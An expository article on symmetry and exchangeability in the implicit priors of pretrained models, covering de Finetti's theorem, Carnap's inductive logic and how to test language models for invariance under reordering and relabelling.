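# Symmetry and exchangeability in the implicit priors of pretrained models

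## What a model's prior is, and what it means for it to be symmetric

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large body of data before anyone applies it to a particular task. Language models, which predict text, are the familiar kind; others fill in the missing column of a table or continue a sequence of numbers. The probabilities that such a model assigns to possible data before it receives any observations from the task are its *implicit prior*. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the distribution that a reasoner starts from and revises as data arrive. A statistician chooses a prior and writes it down, whereas a pretrained model's prior results from its training data, architecture and training procedure. Anyone who wants to know that prior has to recover it from the model's outputs.

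Some priors should have symmetries. A person about to draw balls from an urn usually has no reason to think "red, then blue" more likely than "blue, then red". A person who knows only that two suspects are named Smith and Jones has no reason to suspect Smith more. A model's answers will depend on the arbitrary order in which someone pasted the data if its prior lacks the first symmetry, and on the suspects' surnames if it lacks the second.

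### From next-token probabilities to a prior

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these one-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole string, by the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left-hand side is a joint distribution over all the observations. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) points out that any joint distribution factorises this way, and that multiplying the one-step probabilities a model learns gives a distribution over complete observations. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) make the same product central to their mathematical account of how language models work. So a model that only outputs next-token probabilities still assigns a probability to every string that fits in its context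 window.

A model's joint distribution over observations fixes all its later predictions. The probability of the next observation, given the ones already seen, is the joint probability of the longer string divided by that of the shorter one. The distribution before any data can therefore be called a prior, because it contains both a first guess and a complete rule for learning from any data set. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe specifying predictions directly as a form of "Bayesian learning without the prior", because a prior may be implicit in the predictions and can often be recovered from them afterwards.

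The first guess alone reveals little about a prior. A coin known to be fair gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. So does a coin picked at random from two, one of which lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%, an example from Cosma Shalizi's notes, *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012). After one head, the probability of another is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 5/8 for the picked coin, because the head is evidence that it is the 75% coin. The two priors therefore differ only after the first factor of the product.

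A language model's prompt usually contains instructions even when it contains no examples. The first factor is then conditional on those instructions, so the implicit prior "before any data" is the prior given the instructions, and different wording can produce a different prior.

Researchers can say what a model's prior should be when they know how its training data were generated, which they don't for a model trained on the web. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on strings of 0s and 1s. For each string, they drew a hidden probability of a 1 uniformly between 0 and 1, then used it to draw the digits. The usual training loss is lowest when the model outputs the *posterior predictive*, which is the probability of the next digit given those already seen, averaged over the hidden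 probability. A trained network only approximates this, but when they recovered the distribution over the hidden probability from the model with an empty prompt, it was close to the uniform distribution used to generate the training strings.

### Reordering and relabelling

A permutation rearranges a finite collection without dropping or duplicating any item. Permuting the *positions* of the observations is different from permuting the *names* that appear in them.

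*Reordering* presents the same observations in another sequence. *Relabelling* swaps names, symbols or class labels consistently throughout the input. Reordering the string 110 can give 101 or 011, while relabelling it by swapping 0 and 1 gives 001. Reordering always preserves the number of 1s, but relabelling usually changes it. In a prompt that shows a language model ten film reviews, each marked A or B, reordering moves the reviews around, while relabelling swaps A and B throughout, including in the answer options. Swapping the letters in only half the reviews would change the evidence, so no symmetry would apply.

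What the output should do depends on the operation. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, give the standard definitions for a function f and a transformation g. The function is *invariant* if transforming the input leaves the output alone:

f(g·x) = f(x)

It is *equivariant* if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

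In the film review example, a model's prediction for the eleventh review should be invariant to reordering the first ten. It should be equivariant under relabelling: if the model gave A a probability of 0.8 before the labels were swapped, it should give B 0.8 afterwards. If it still gave A 0.8, its prediction would be following the letter rather than what the letter stands for.

A model's predictions can be invariant to the order of the rows but still depend on how the classes are labelled. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers four transformers pretrained to predict labels for a new table from its labelled rows. The architecture makes all four invariant to row order, but none passes the test of relabelling the classes. In tests of the Mitra model family on 48 datasets, the largest shift in a predicted probability averaged 1 to 3 percentage points after reordering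 the rows and 18 to 20 after swapping the class labels.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is *exchangeable* if its joint distribution is symmetric under reordering, meaning that every ordering of the same observations has the same joint probability. Bruno de Finetti built a theory on this condition in a 1928 paper, available in English through Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015), in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. He required all sequences of n trials with h successes to be equally probable. The paper gives examples where this is unreasonable, such as a marksman's shots, which improve with practice and worsen with fatigue, and rainy days, which come in spells. The rain example is a case for *partial exchangeability*, where orderings are equally probable only if they keep some stated structure, such as how often rain follows sun.

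Exchangeable observations need not be independent. Shalizi's two-coin example is exchangeable because the probability of a string depends only on its number of heads, yet each toss carries information about the others. After h heads in n tosses, the odds that the coin is the one with a 75% chance of heads are 3 to the power 2h − n. Exchangeability expresses a judgement about information, as Fortini and Petrone stress, and is not a claim about physics. An urn's contents are definite, but the person drawing from it judges that the order of the draws is uninformative.

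De Finetti's theorem connects this judgement to a prior in the ordinary sense. Take an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that is exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every string with h ones,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p)

The right-hand side describes drawing a hidden frequency p from μ, then tossing a coin with that frequency n times. The theorem derives this hidden quantity and its prior from a symmetry of observable strings, without assuming either. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the result to language models, which are trained without an explicit hidden variable. If a model's sequence of predictions is exchangeable, such a variable exists implicitly. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies de Finetti's representation only to transformers whose joint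 distribution has this symmetry, which it calls "in-context exchangeable".

De Finetti's theorem holds only approximately for a finite context, because some short exchangeable sequences are not mixtures of coin tosses. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) repeats the classic example in which 01 and 10 each have probability 1/2, so μ would have to put all its weight on p = 0 and also all of it on p = 1. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) shows that the distribution of the first k of n exchangeable binary observations is within 4k/n of some mixture of coin tosses, in a standard measure of distance between distributions. The error is therefore small when k is much smaller than the context length n.

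A model's predictions can ignore the order of past observations without the model being exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone give the full condition, which also requires that, given any past, the next two observations be equally probable in either order. For example, the rule that gives the next binary digit a probability of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) of being 1 after r ones and s zeros is exchangeable. Sampling from it at a "temperature" of 0.5, which makes the output less random, squares the probabilities of 0 and 1 and rescales them to sum to one. The predictions still depend only on the counts, but 110 now has probability 1/2 · 4/5 · 1/10 = 1/25 and 101 has probability 1/2 · 1/5 · 1/2 = 1/20, so the rule is no longer exchangeable.

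Nor can one take the symmetry for granted at the default setting. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), language models generally break the equations that an exact Bayesian predictor would obey when the data are exchangeable, although their predictions may stay close to a Bayesian reference all the same. (Weaker conditions exist too, among them the martingale property, under which predictions do not shift on average as the model generates further observations itself.)

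### A worked example

The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for a hidden frequency p. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, so Beta(1,1) is flat and Beta(2,1), with density 2p, puts more weight on larger values of p.

Under Beta(1,1), de Finetti's formula gives the string 110 the probability ∫ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The integral is the same for 101 and 011, because only the counts enter it. The chain rule agrees by another route. The one-step rule for this prior is the (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) used above, so 110 comes to 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 and 011 to 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2, both 1/12. The factors differ and the products match. Swapping 0 and 1 changes nothing either: 001 also has probability 1/12. (De Finetti derived the one-step rule in 1928 and complained even then that people abused it, since it is exactly right only for the flat prior.)

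The digits are still exchangeable under Beta(2,1), so 110, 101 and 011 all have the same probability, ∫ 2p³(1 − p) dp = 1/10. But relabelling symmetry fails, because 001, which is 110 with the digits swapped, has probability ∫ 2p²(1 − p)² dp = 1/15.

A prior can also be symmetric under swapping 0 and 1 without being symmetric under reordering. Suppose the first digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later digit repeats the one before it with probability 3/4. Swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change the probability of any sequence, but 110 is three times as probable as its reordering 101.

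| String | Beta(1,1) | Beta(2,1) | Repeating digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 9/32 |
| 110 | 1/12 | 1/10 | 3/32 |
| 101 | 1/12 | 1/10 | 1/32 |
| 011 | 1/12 | 1/10 | 3/32 |
| 100 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 3/32 |
| 010 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 1/32 |
| 001 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 3/32 |
| 000 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 9/32 |

Relabelling reverses the order of the table's rows, so a column is symmetric under relabelling if it reads the same from bottom to top as from top to bottom. A column is exchangeable if strings with equal numbers of 1s have equal entries. An exchangeable prior is also symmetric under relabelling if and only if μ is symmetric around p = 1/2. For a Beta distribution, this means a = b.

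### Symmetric before the data, lopsided after

A model with a symmetric prior can still come to favor one outcome if the data are lopsided. The transformer that Aswadi and colleagues trained had a nearly flat prior over the hidden frequency. They gave it a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. Exact Bayesian updating on that prompt turns Beta(1,1) into Beta(6,28), which lowers the probability that the next digit is a 1 from 1/2 to 6/34, or about 18%. The distribution recovered from the model was close to Beta(6,28).

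If the prior is symmetric, swapping the evidence should swap the conclusion. After 27 ones and 5 zeros, the posterior should be Beta(28,6), and the probability that a 1 comes next should be 28/34. Bloem-Reddy and Teh state the general result that, if a transformation leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, predictions are equivariant exactly when the joint distribution of inputs and outputs is invariant. Likewise, if a witness saw Smith at the scene, a model should assign Smith a higher probability of guilt. To test whether the model favours a name, one can exchange "Smith" and "Jones" everywhere in the case file and check whether their probabilities swap completely. Comparing the two probabilities in a single run shows a bias only when nothing in the file distinguishes Smith from Jones.

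The first step in working on a trained model is therefore to choose which symmetries the task calls for, since shuffling the days of a weather record, for example, destroys information that a good forecast would use. The next steps are to extract the prior from the model and test it against each chosen symmetry. When a test fails, researchers look for the cause in the architecture and the training data, and which repair is worthwhile depends on what they find.

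## Choosing which symmetries to require

Logicians have debated since the 1920s which symmetries a prior should have. The debate belongs to inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports conclusions that it does not prove. In *Pure Inductive Logic* (2015), Paris and Vencovská pose the field's central question in its simplest form. They ask what probability an agent should give to each sentence of a formal language that describes its world, if it does not know what any name or predicate in the language means. Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who developed much of the field from the 1940s on, called such an agent a "robot".

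The book opens with the toss before a cricket match. Both captains consider the toss fair whichever of them calls. They would still consider it fair if they knew the coin was biased, as long as the caller didn't know which side it favoured, because the symmetry is in the caller's information rather than in the coin.

### Four candidate principles

Suppose a medical trial has patients a, b, c and so on, and two predicates, "recovered" and "had a side effect". A *complete description* specifies, for every patient, whether each predicate holds. The two predicates sort the patients into four types: recovery with a side effect, recovery without one, a side effect without recovery, and neither. Logicians call these types *atoms*.

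*Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic* (Paris and Vencovská, 2018) defines the main symmetry principles that logicians have proposed for such a language. Each principle requires that a certain kind of swap leave every probability unchanged.

| Principle | What changes places | Two statements that get the same probability |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exchangeability | Individuals | "a recovered and b did not"; "b recovered and a did not" |
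| Predicate exchangeability | Predicates | "a and b recovered"; "a and b had side effects" |
| Strong negation | A predicate and its opposite | "a and b recovered"; "neither a nor b recovered" |
| Atom exchangeability | Types | "a and b recovered with side effects, c recovered without"; "a and b recovered with side effects, c had neither" |

Constant exchangeability is the oldest and least disputed of these symmetries. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced it in 1924 as the "permutation postulate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Carnap defended it in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) by arguing that inductive logic should treat all individuals alike. For example, if we know only that patients a and b recovered, then c and d are equally likely to recover. Constant exchangeability is the same as the exchangeability of the previous section when the "individuals"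 are successive positions in a sequence, and is a symmetry under relabelling when they are people with names.

With a single predicate, strong negation requires the prior to stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped. The Beta(2,1) prior from the worked example therefore fails strong negation, although it satisfies constant exchangeability.

Atom exchangeability is the most demanding of the four. It requires the probability of a complete description to depend only on the sizes of the groups of patients who share a type, not on which type each group has. The four types can be permuted in 24 ways. Swapping and negating predicates produces only the eight permutations that preserve the number of predicates on which any two types differ. Atom exchangeability also requires invariance under the other sixteen, so a prior that satisfies it cannot reflect that "recovered with a side effect" is more like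 "recovered without a side effect" than like "not recovered, no side effect".

Any doctor would reject the last three principles for this trial, because recovery is not interchangeable with a side effect. The principles are plausible only to someone who doesn't know what the predicates mean. A language model's predictions reflect the meanings of most words, so each principle needs a separate justification in each task.

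### Carnap's rule

The four principles allow many priors. Johnson narrowed the choice by also assuming the *sufficientness postulate*. Suppose that every observation falls into one of k types and that nⱼ of the first n fell into type j. Under the postulate, the probability that the next observation is of type j can depend only on nⱼ and n, not on how the remaining observations divide among the other types.

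Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, sets out what follows. Assume that the observations are exchangeable but not independent, and that every finite sequence has positive probability. The probability that type j comes next must then be (nⱼ + αⱼ)/(n + Σα), with one constant α for each type. The constants are all positive if the sequence can go on for ever. If the types are also symmetric, the constants are equal. Writing λ for their sum gives Carnap's rule:

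P(next is type j) = (nⱼ + λ/k)/(n + λ)

(The derivation needs at least three types. With two, nⱼ and n already determine how many observations fell into the other type, so the postulate excludes nothing and something else has to take its place.)

The rule is a weighted average of the observed frequency nⱼ/n, with weight n/(n + λ), and the initial probability 1/k, with weight λ/(n + λ). One can think of λ as a number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the types before the real ones arrive. Suppose there are four types and seven of the first ten observations were of type j. The probability that the next one is also of type j is 70% for λ = 0, 57% for λ = 4 and 34% for λ = 40, and it approaches 25% as λ grows.

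Both extreme values of λ are unattractive. If λ = 0, three successes in three trials make a fourth success certain, which Carnap found hardly acceptable. If λ is infinite, evidence never changes the probabilities. In 1945 Carnap favoured λ = k, which for two types gives the (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) rule of the previous section. By 1952 he was comparing the choice of an inductive method to the choice of a saw or a car, which its owner replaces when it no longer serves its purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later retreated from this view and preferred to choose on grounds of principle.

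Every value of λ satisfies all four symmetry principles. Two models could therefore pass the same symmetry tests perfectly and still differ widely in how much they learn from ten examples.

### More symmetry can be worse

With one predicate, "recovered", and three patients, a, b and c, there are 2³ = 8 complete descriptions of who recovers. It seems natural to give each description probability 1/8, since nothing favours one over another. If a and b recover, two descriptions remain, one in which c recovers and one in which c does not, and they are equally probable. The probability that c recovers is therefore 1/2, the same as before the trial began.

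The alternative is to give equal weight to the four possible *counts* of recoveries (0, 1, 2 or 3) and to divide each count's share equally among its descriptions. This is the flat Beta(1,1) prior of the worked example, with 1/4 for "all three recover" and 1/12 for "only a and b recover". After two recoveries, the probability of a third is

(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

Carnap did the first calculation for 101 individuals. If the first 100 are all positive, equal weight on descriptions still gives a probability of 1/2 that the last one is positive. It would also give 1/2 if the first 100 were all negative.

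The prior that prevents learning has *more* symmetry than the one that allows it. Both are unchanged when patients trade places, or when "recovered" and "not recovered" trade places for everyone. But the prior that prevents learning, which puts equal weight on descriptions, is also unchanged when the outcome flips for patient c alone. This extra symmetry prevents learning because it makes c's recovery as probable as c's failure to recover, whatever happened to a and b.

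Constant exchangeability implies that seeing one patient recover never lowers the probability that another will, provided the sequence of patients can go on for ever, but on its own it does not imply that the probability rises. Smithson goes further in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, arguing that giving equal probability to cases we cannot tell apart supports scepticism about induction, if it supports either side.

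Requiring too much symmetry can also produce the opposite failure. *Symmetry's End?* (Paris and Vencovská, 2011) examines a principle meant to cover all the other symmetry principles. If the whole system of sentences can be rearranged so that one sentence takes another's place, and the rearrangement preserves all logical relations, the two sentences must have equal probability. For languages like the one in the trial, the only prior that satisfies this principle is Carnap's rule with λ = 0. With one predicate, that prior gives probability 1/2 to "everyone recovers" and 1/2 to "no one does", so a single recovery makes all the others certain. If the agent starts out knowing of two positive cases, no prior satisfies the principle. The paper concludes that symmetry "by itself" is too generous a notion to base rational probabilities on.

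### Indifference and the division into cases

The *principle of indifference* gives equal probability to any cases between which one has no reason to choose, but the answer depends on how one divides up the cases. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats an example from Keynes in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The probability of France is 1/3 if these are treated as three cases, but 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are grouped together as the British Isles. Choosing between eight descriptions and four counts raises the same problem. Carnap admitted that indifference could not justify his preference for the counts, and he defended that preference by its consequences.

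The two lists of countries differ in length, which might be a reason to favour one of them. Norton therefore prefers an example in which the competing descriptions are mirror images. A glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over this ratio gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine. The ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over that ratio instead gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine than water.

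Requiring invariance works better here than applying the principle of indifference. If swapping "wine" and "water" must leave the distribution unchanged, the probability of more water than wine must be 1/2. A density proportional to 1/x, where x is the ratio of the two, meets this condition. Countless other densities do too, so the symmetry determines this one probability but not the rest of the distribution.

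Norton allows such a requirement only between *symmetric descriptions*. The two must describe the same possibilities, and a single relabelling must turn the first into the second and the second back into the first. The wine and water descriptions meet these conditions, but the two lists of countries don't, because no relabelling turns a list of three into a list of two. A language model that gives France a probability of 1/3 on one multiple-choice question and 1/2 on the other has therefore broken no symmetry, although its answers contradict each other.

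Norton himself concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, because some problems have several competing symmetries even among perfectly symmetric descriptions. He may be right about ignorance, but his conclusion doesn't help with a language model, whose next-token probabilities sum to one even when the model has little relevant information.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, from 1946, challenges symmetry between predicates. In Paris and Vencovská's version, something is grue if it is green before the first of next month and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far was green, and therefore also grue. If the two predicates are interchangeable, the evidence supports equally well that next month's emeralds will be green and that they will be grue, which would make them blue.

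The puzzle has the same structure as the three-patient example. Suppose that emeralds can only be green or blue, and let "bleen" be the reverse of grue. Swapping green with grue and blue with bleen keeps the colours of this month's emeralds the same and reverses the colours of next month's. A prior unchanged by this swap must give green and blue equal probability next month, however many green emeralds have turned up. So any prior that uses this month's emeralds to predict next month's has to break the symmetry between green and grue, and the only question is what justifies breaking it.

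Paris and Vencovská answer that our background knowledge about the two predicates differs. People learn at school that emeralds are green and never hear that this might change. If the example had been about British road-tax discs, which were due to change colour on the first of January, the "grue" prediction would have been the sensible one. Carnap answered that the definition of grue includes a date, unlike that of green, and that choosing the predicates of a language is a separate, practical problem. The two answers are compatible, but Carnap's is not enough on its own, because a predicate defined with a date can still be a good guide, as the road-tax discs show.

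Both answers draw on what the reasoner knows about the predicates. Someone testing a language model can invent the words "blick" and "dax" and, if the prompt defines them symmetrically, require that swapping them in the prompt also swaps them in the model's predictions. The requirement no longer applies if only one definition mentions a date.

### Analogy

Under Carnap's rule, evidence about one type never gives special support to a similar type. Let λ = 4 in the trial with four types, and suppose that four of ten patients recovered with a side effect. The probability that the next patient does so is 5/14, whether the other six patients recovered without a side effect or neither recovered nor had a side effect, although their recovery seems relevant. The sufficientness postulate guarantees this because it requires the probability to depend only on the counts nⱼ and n.

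Dropping the postulate removes only part of the difficulty. Two types are closer the fewer predicates they differ on, and one could require that a type closer to the target always give it more support than a more distant type does, whatever else is known. Paris and Vencovská report that, with one predicate, nearly every prior that satisfies constant exchangeability, predicate exchangeability and strong negation also meets this requirement. With two predicates only a handful do, and with three or more none does. A weaker requirement compares two types only when one of them shares with the target every feature that the other shares, and at least one more. Priors that meet it exist for any number of predicates, for example those that update the probability of each predicate separately and multiply the results.

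Brian Skyrms proposed a different repair, which Huttegger describes. It mixes several priors of Carnap's kind, so that observing one outcome on a wheel of fortune also raises the probability of its neighbours. The mixture is still exchangeable, and the influence of the neighbours fades as observations accumulate. This fading is reasonable if similarity is only an initial guess about how the wheel behaves, but less so if something keeps linking the outcomes.

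### Patterned sequences

The objections so far concern symmetry between predicates and types, but Wolfgang Schwarz objects to exchangeability itself in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025). His example is a coin whose first 20 tosses came out HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. He thinks heads is now more likely than tails, since the sequence may well go on alternating. He sees no reason to favour either after THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten heads and ten tails. Exchangeability requires the same prediction in both cases, so he concludes that a rational reasoner's probabilities are not exchangeable.

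Only a slight departure from exchangeability is needed to reach his verdict. Suppose a prior gives the strictly alternating sequence a probability of one in a million and the rest to a coin with a flat prior over its frequency of heads. The coin hypothesis gives any particular string of ten heads and ten tails a probability of 1 in 3,879,876. After 20 alternating tosses, the alternating hypothesis has a probability of about 80%, and heads on the next toss has a probability of about 90%. After the scrambled string, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. This prior differs from an exchangeable one by a millionth, and a test on randomly drawn strings would almost never reveal the difference, even though the two priors give very different predictions after the alternating string.

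Schwarz suggests a way to partly preserve exchangeability. The prior gives a finite list of patterned sequences some probability of their own. The rest of the prior can still be a mixture of coins, as in de Finetti's theorem, because such a mixture gives any single infinite sequence probability zero unless some coin in it always lands the same way.

The objection is a good reason not to require exchangeability of everyone who knows nothing about a sequence, but it doesn't apply to someone who assumes exchangeability because they know how the sequence arose. If a person writes 21 results on cards, shuffles them thoroughly and turns over 20, an alternating run is a coincidence. It doesn't help predict the last card, because shuffling makes the order uninformative whatever produced the results.

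### Partial and Markov exchangeability

De Finetti's own response to cases where exchangeability fails was to weaken it to partial exchangeability. The structure that the orderings must keep can be group membership. In a trial with men and women, the men may trade places with one another and so may the women, but no man trades places with a woman. Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives the matching version of de Finetti's theorem. If both groups could be extended indefinitely, the probability of a particular set of results, with s recoveries among n men and t among m women, is

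∫∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ θᵗ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵗ dμ(p, θ)

Here p is the hidden recovery rate for men, θ is the rate for women, and μ is a joint prior over the two rates.

The joint prior μ determines how much one group's results affect predictions for the other. If μ makes the two rates independent, the men's results don't affect predictions for the women. If μ puts all its weight on p = θ, the distinction between men and women disappears and full exchangeability returns. For the cases in between, de Finetti suggested densities proportional to e^(−A(p − θ)²), where a large A keeps the two rates close together.

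Suppose 8 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women recovered after taking a drug. With a flat prior and full exchangeability, the next woman's chance of recovery is (10 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 1/2. With independent flat priors for the two groups, it is (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/4. Pooling is a mistake here if the drug works differently in women. But if no woman had yet received the drug, pooling would give the first woman a 3/4 chance, whereas separate priors would not use the men's results and would give her 1/2. A prior with a moderate A avoids both extremes, and the data determine how similar the groups are taken to be.

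Influence between groups fades with more data under partial exchangeability, as it does under Skyrms's proposal. Huttegger makes the influence last by weakening the symmetry further. With three or more outcomes and some additional assumptions, each observation of a man counts as a fixed fraction β of an observation of a woman in predictions for women. Suppose the outcomes are "better", "unchanged" and "worse", each with α = 1, and that 2 of 4 women and 8 of 10 men got better. The next woman's chance of getting better is 3/7, or 43%, if β = 0, and 7/12, or 58%, if β = 1/2. However, if the trial keeps adding men and women in steady proportions, predictions for women approach a mixture of the two groups' frequencies instead of the women's own, which is a fault unless the groups remain linked.

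For sequences in time, the symmetry should preserve how many transitions of each kind occur. Zaman (1984) credits de Finetti with the idea of *Markov exchangeability*, which requires all strings with the same first letter and the same transition counts to be equally probable. Let 0 stand for a dry day and 1 for a rainy one. The strings 00101 and 01001 must be equally probable because both start dry and contain one transition from dry to dry, two from dry to rainy and one from rainy to dry. The string 00011 also has two rainy days out of five, but its transitions are different, so its probability may differ. Under the repeating-digits prior of the worked example, 00101 and 01001 each have probability 3/512, and 00011 has probability 27/512.

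*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves the corresponding theorem. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A process that is certain to keep returning to its starting state is Markov exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains. The hidden quantity is a table of transition probabilities instead of a single frequency.

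This partly answers Schwarz. The 20 alternating tosses contain nine transitions out of tails, all of them to heads. With a flat prior on each transition probability, the chance of heads next is (9 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 10/11. A rule that uses only the previous toss can't learn the repeating pattern HHT, because heads is followed by heads about as often as by tails, but a rule that uses more of the previous tosses can. *Nonparametric Bayesian assessment of the order of dependence for binary sequences* (2004) uses partial exchangeability "of order k" to infer from the data how far back the dependence reaches.

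Schwarz rejects these weaker symmetries too. If a reasoner gives some probability to a fair coin, a Markov chain and a fixed pattern such as heads on every prime-numbered toss, their prior is a mixture of all three, and the mixture has no interesting symmetry. He seems to be right about this. But no reasoner can take every pattern seriously. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for any computable method of a broad class, including Carnap's, there is a computable pattern that the method never comes to accept, even if every observation fits it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural priors over languages rich enough for arithmetic are not computable at all. A trained network is computable, so it cannot be the ideal mixture, which would allow for every computable pattern, and someone has to decide which patterns are worth including.

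### A demand of reason or an assumption

Carnap and de Finetti used the same equation for symmetry between individuals but disagreed about whether rationality requires it. In his early work, Carnap thought it does for anyone without evidence that distinguishes the individuals. De Finetti, as Huttegger explains, regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement about a particular learning situation. Such a judgement presupposes some knowledge, for instance that the draws come from one urn and that nobody is sorting the balls. Someone who makes this judgement and then violates it in their predictions is inconsistent, but declining to make it is not a mistake.

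Carnap later required symmetry only of an initial function, which he called credibility. A reasoner's actual beliefs, or credences, come from updating this function on evidence, and Carnap wrote that "a nonsymmetric credence function may still be rational" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He also in effect limited symmetry to individuals "of the same logical nature", which excludes names that mark positions in an ordering, such as dates, and objects whose distinguishing properties are already known.

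A pretrained model resembles Carnap's reasoner after the evidence has come in, because its implicit prior, though formed before it sees the data in the prompt, already reflects a very large amount of training text. This is a reason to side with de Finetti when testing such a model. Anyone who requires a symmetry of it is making an assumption about the task and should be able to state that assumption.

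### A rule for choosing

The replies to the objections have a common element. Green and grue, men and women, dated and shuffled tosses all differ in what the reasoner knows about them. This suggests a rule: *require invariance only under swaps that preserve everything the model has been told or may legitimately know.*

To apply it, separate the background from the observations. The background K contains what the prompt says about how the data arose and what the symbols mean, along with any general knowledge that the model may use. A swap g qualifies if it leaves K unchanged. For any observations E and any hypothesis h, the model's probabilities should then satisfy

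P(g·h | g·E, K) = P(h | E, K)

The swap applies to both the observations and the hypothesis, as in the case of Smith and Jones. If it leaves the observations unchanged, h and g·h must be equally probable. Carnap makes this argument about two patients about whom there is no evidence.

The word "legitimately" excludes information that a model may have learned but should not use. Surnames, for example, carry statistical information about age, origin and income, some of which may be accurate. An employer screening applications may still want, or be legally required, to ignore it. Whether a piece of knowledge belongs in K is therefore a decision for the people who set the task, and it can't be settled mathematically.

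A tester can also create a symmetry by adding background information to the prompt. If the prompt only lists coin tosses, their order might matter, and a model that finds a pattern in it may be reasoning well. If the prompt also states truthfully that someone shuffled the list, including the result still to be predicted, the model's prediction should not depend on the order.

In a clinical trial, patients 12 and 31 are interchangeable if their numbers are arbitrary. If the numbers follow enrolment date and the dose changed halfway through, only patients enrolled in the same period are interchangeable. If sex may affect the outcome, only patients of the same sex are. In a blinded trial, the treatment codes "A" and "B" can be swapped throughout the record, but "aspirin" and "placebo" cannot, because pretraining gave the model information about aspirin's effects.

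The rows of a table can be reordered when each describes a separate unit, such as a house or a customer, and their position carries no information. The order of daily rainfall records matters, so they don't qualify, though Markov exchangeability may be a reasonable substitute. Class labels can be permuted if they are arbitrary codes, such as 0, 1 and 2 for three species of iris, but not if they are levels of pain, because swapping 0 and 1 loses the fact that 1 lies between 0 and 2.

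Reordering the options on a multiple-choice test may change the letter the model picks, but it should not change the option. An option such as "both A and B" has to be rewritten to match the new order, and "none of the above" has to stay last. If examiners tend to put the right answer at C, a model could exploit that habit. Someone who wants the highest possible score might count the habit as legitimate knowledge, but someone who wants to know what the model knows about chemistry would not.

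Famous names have the fewest permitted swaps. If the question is who won two Nobel Prizes, swapping "Marie Curie" for "Albert Einstein" makes a correct answer wrong, and giving both names the same probability would reflect missing knowledge, not fairness. If an arithmetic puzzle gives Curie three apples and Einstein five, facts about the real people don't affect the total, so the names can be swapped. In a fictional court case, the names can be swapped if the instructions say to judge only by the evidence in the file. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a character called Einstein is supposed to be the physicist.

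Reordering the words in a sentence usually changes its meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but report different events. An exchangeable prior over words would give both sentences the same probability, so it would be a poor prior for a language model. Some questions about a sentence still have answers that don't depend on word order. A model asked how many times "the" occurs should answer two for both sentences, even though its prior over text shouldn't be symmetric under reordering.

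## Reading the prior off a trained model

Training gives a network's predictions an implicit prior. The network stores only weights, with no explicit table of prior probabilities, but researchers can recover the prior in several ways.

### How training produces a prior

Suppose a two-step process generates each training string. It first draws a hidden quantity, such as a coin's frequency of heads p, and then draws the data given p. The usual training loss, log loss, is −log q for each token, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

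Take the flat Beta(1,1) prior from the worked example. Of every 60 training strings, about five begin with 110, and on average three of those five continue with a 1. If the network gives a 1 the probability q after 110, its average loss at that point is

−(3/5) log q − (2/5) log(1 − q)

The expected log loss is lowest at q = 3/5, where it equals 0.673. An output of 2/3, the share of 1s in the string so far, gives a loss of 0.683. The best output is also the posterior predictive, since (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5. The training data doesn't include the hidden p. The network only has to match how often each continuation follows each beginning, and those frequencies already average over every p that could have produced the beginning.

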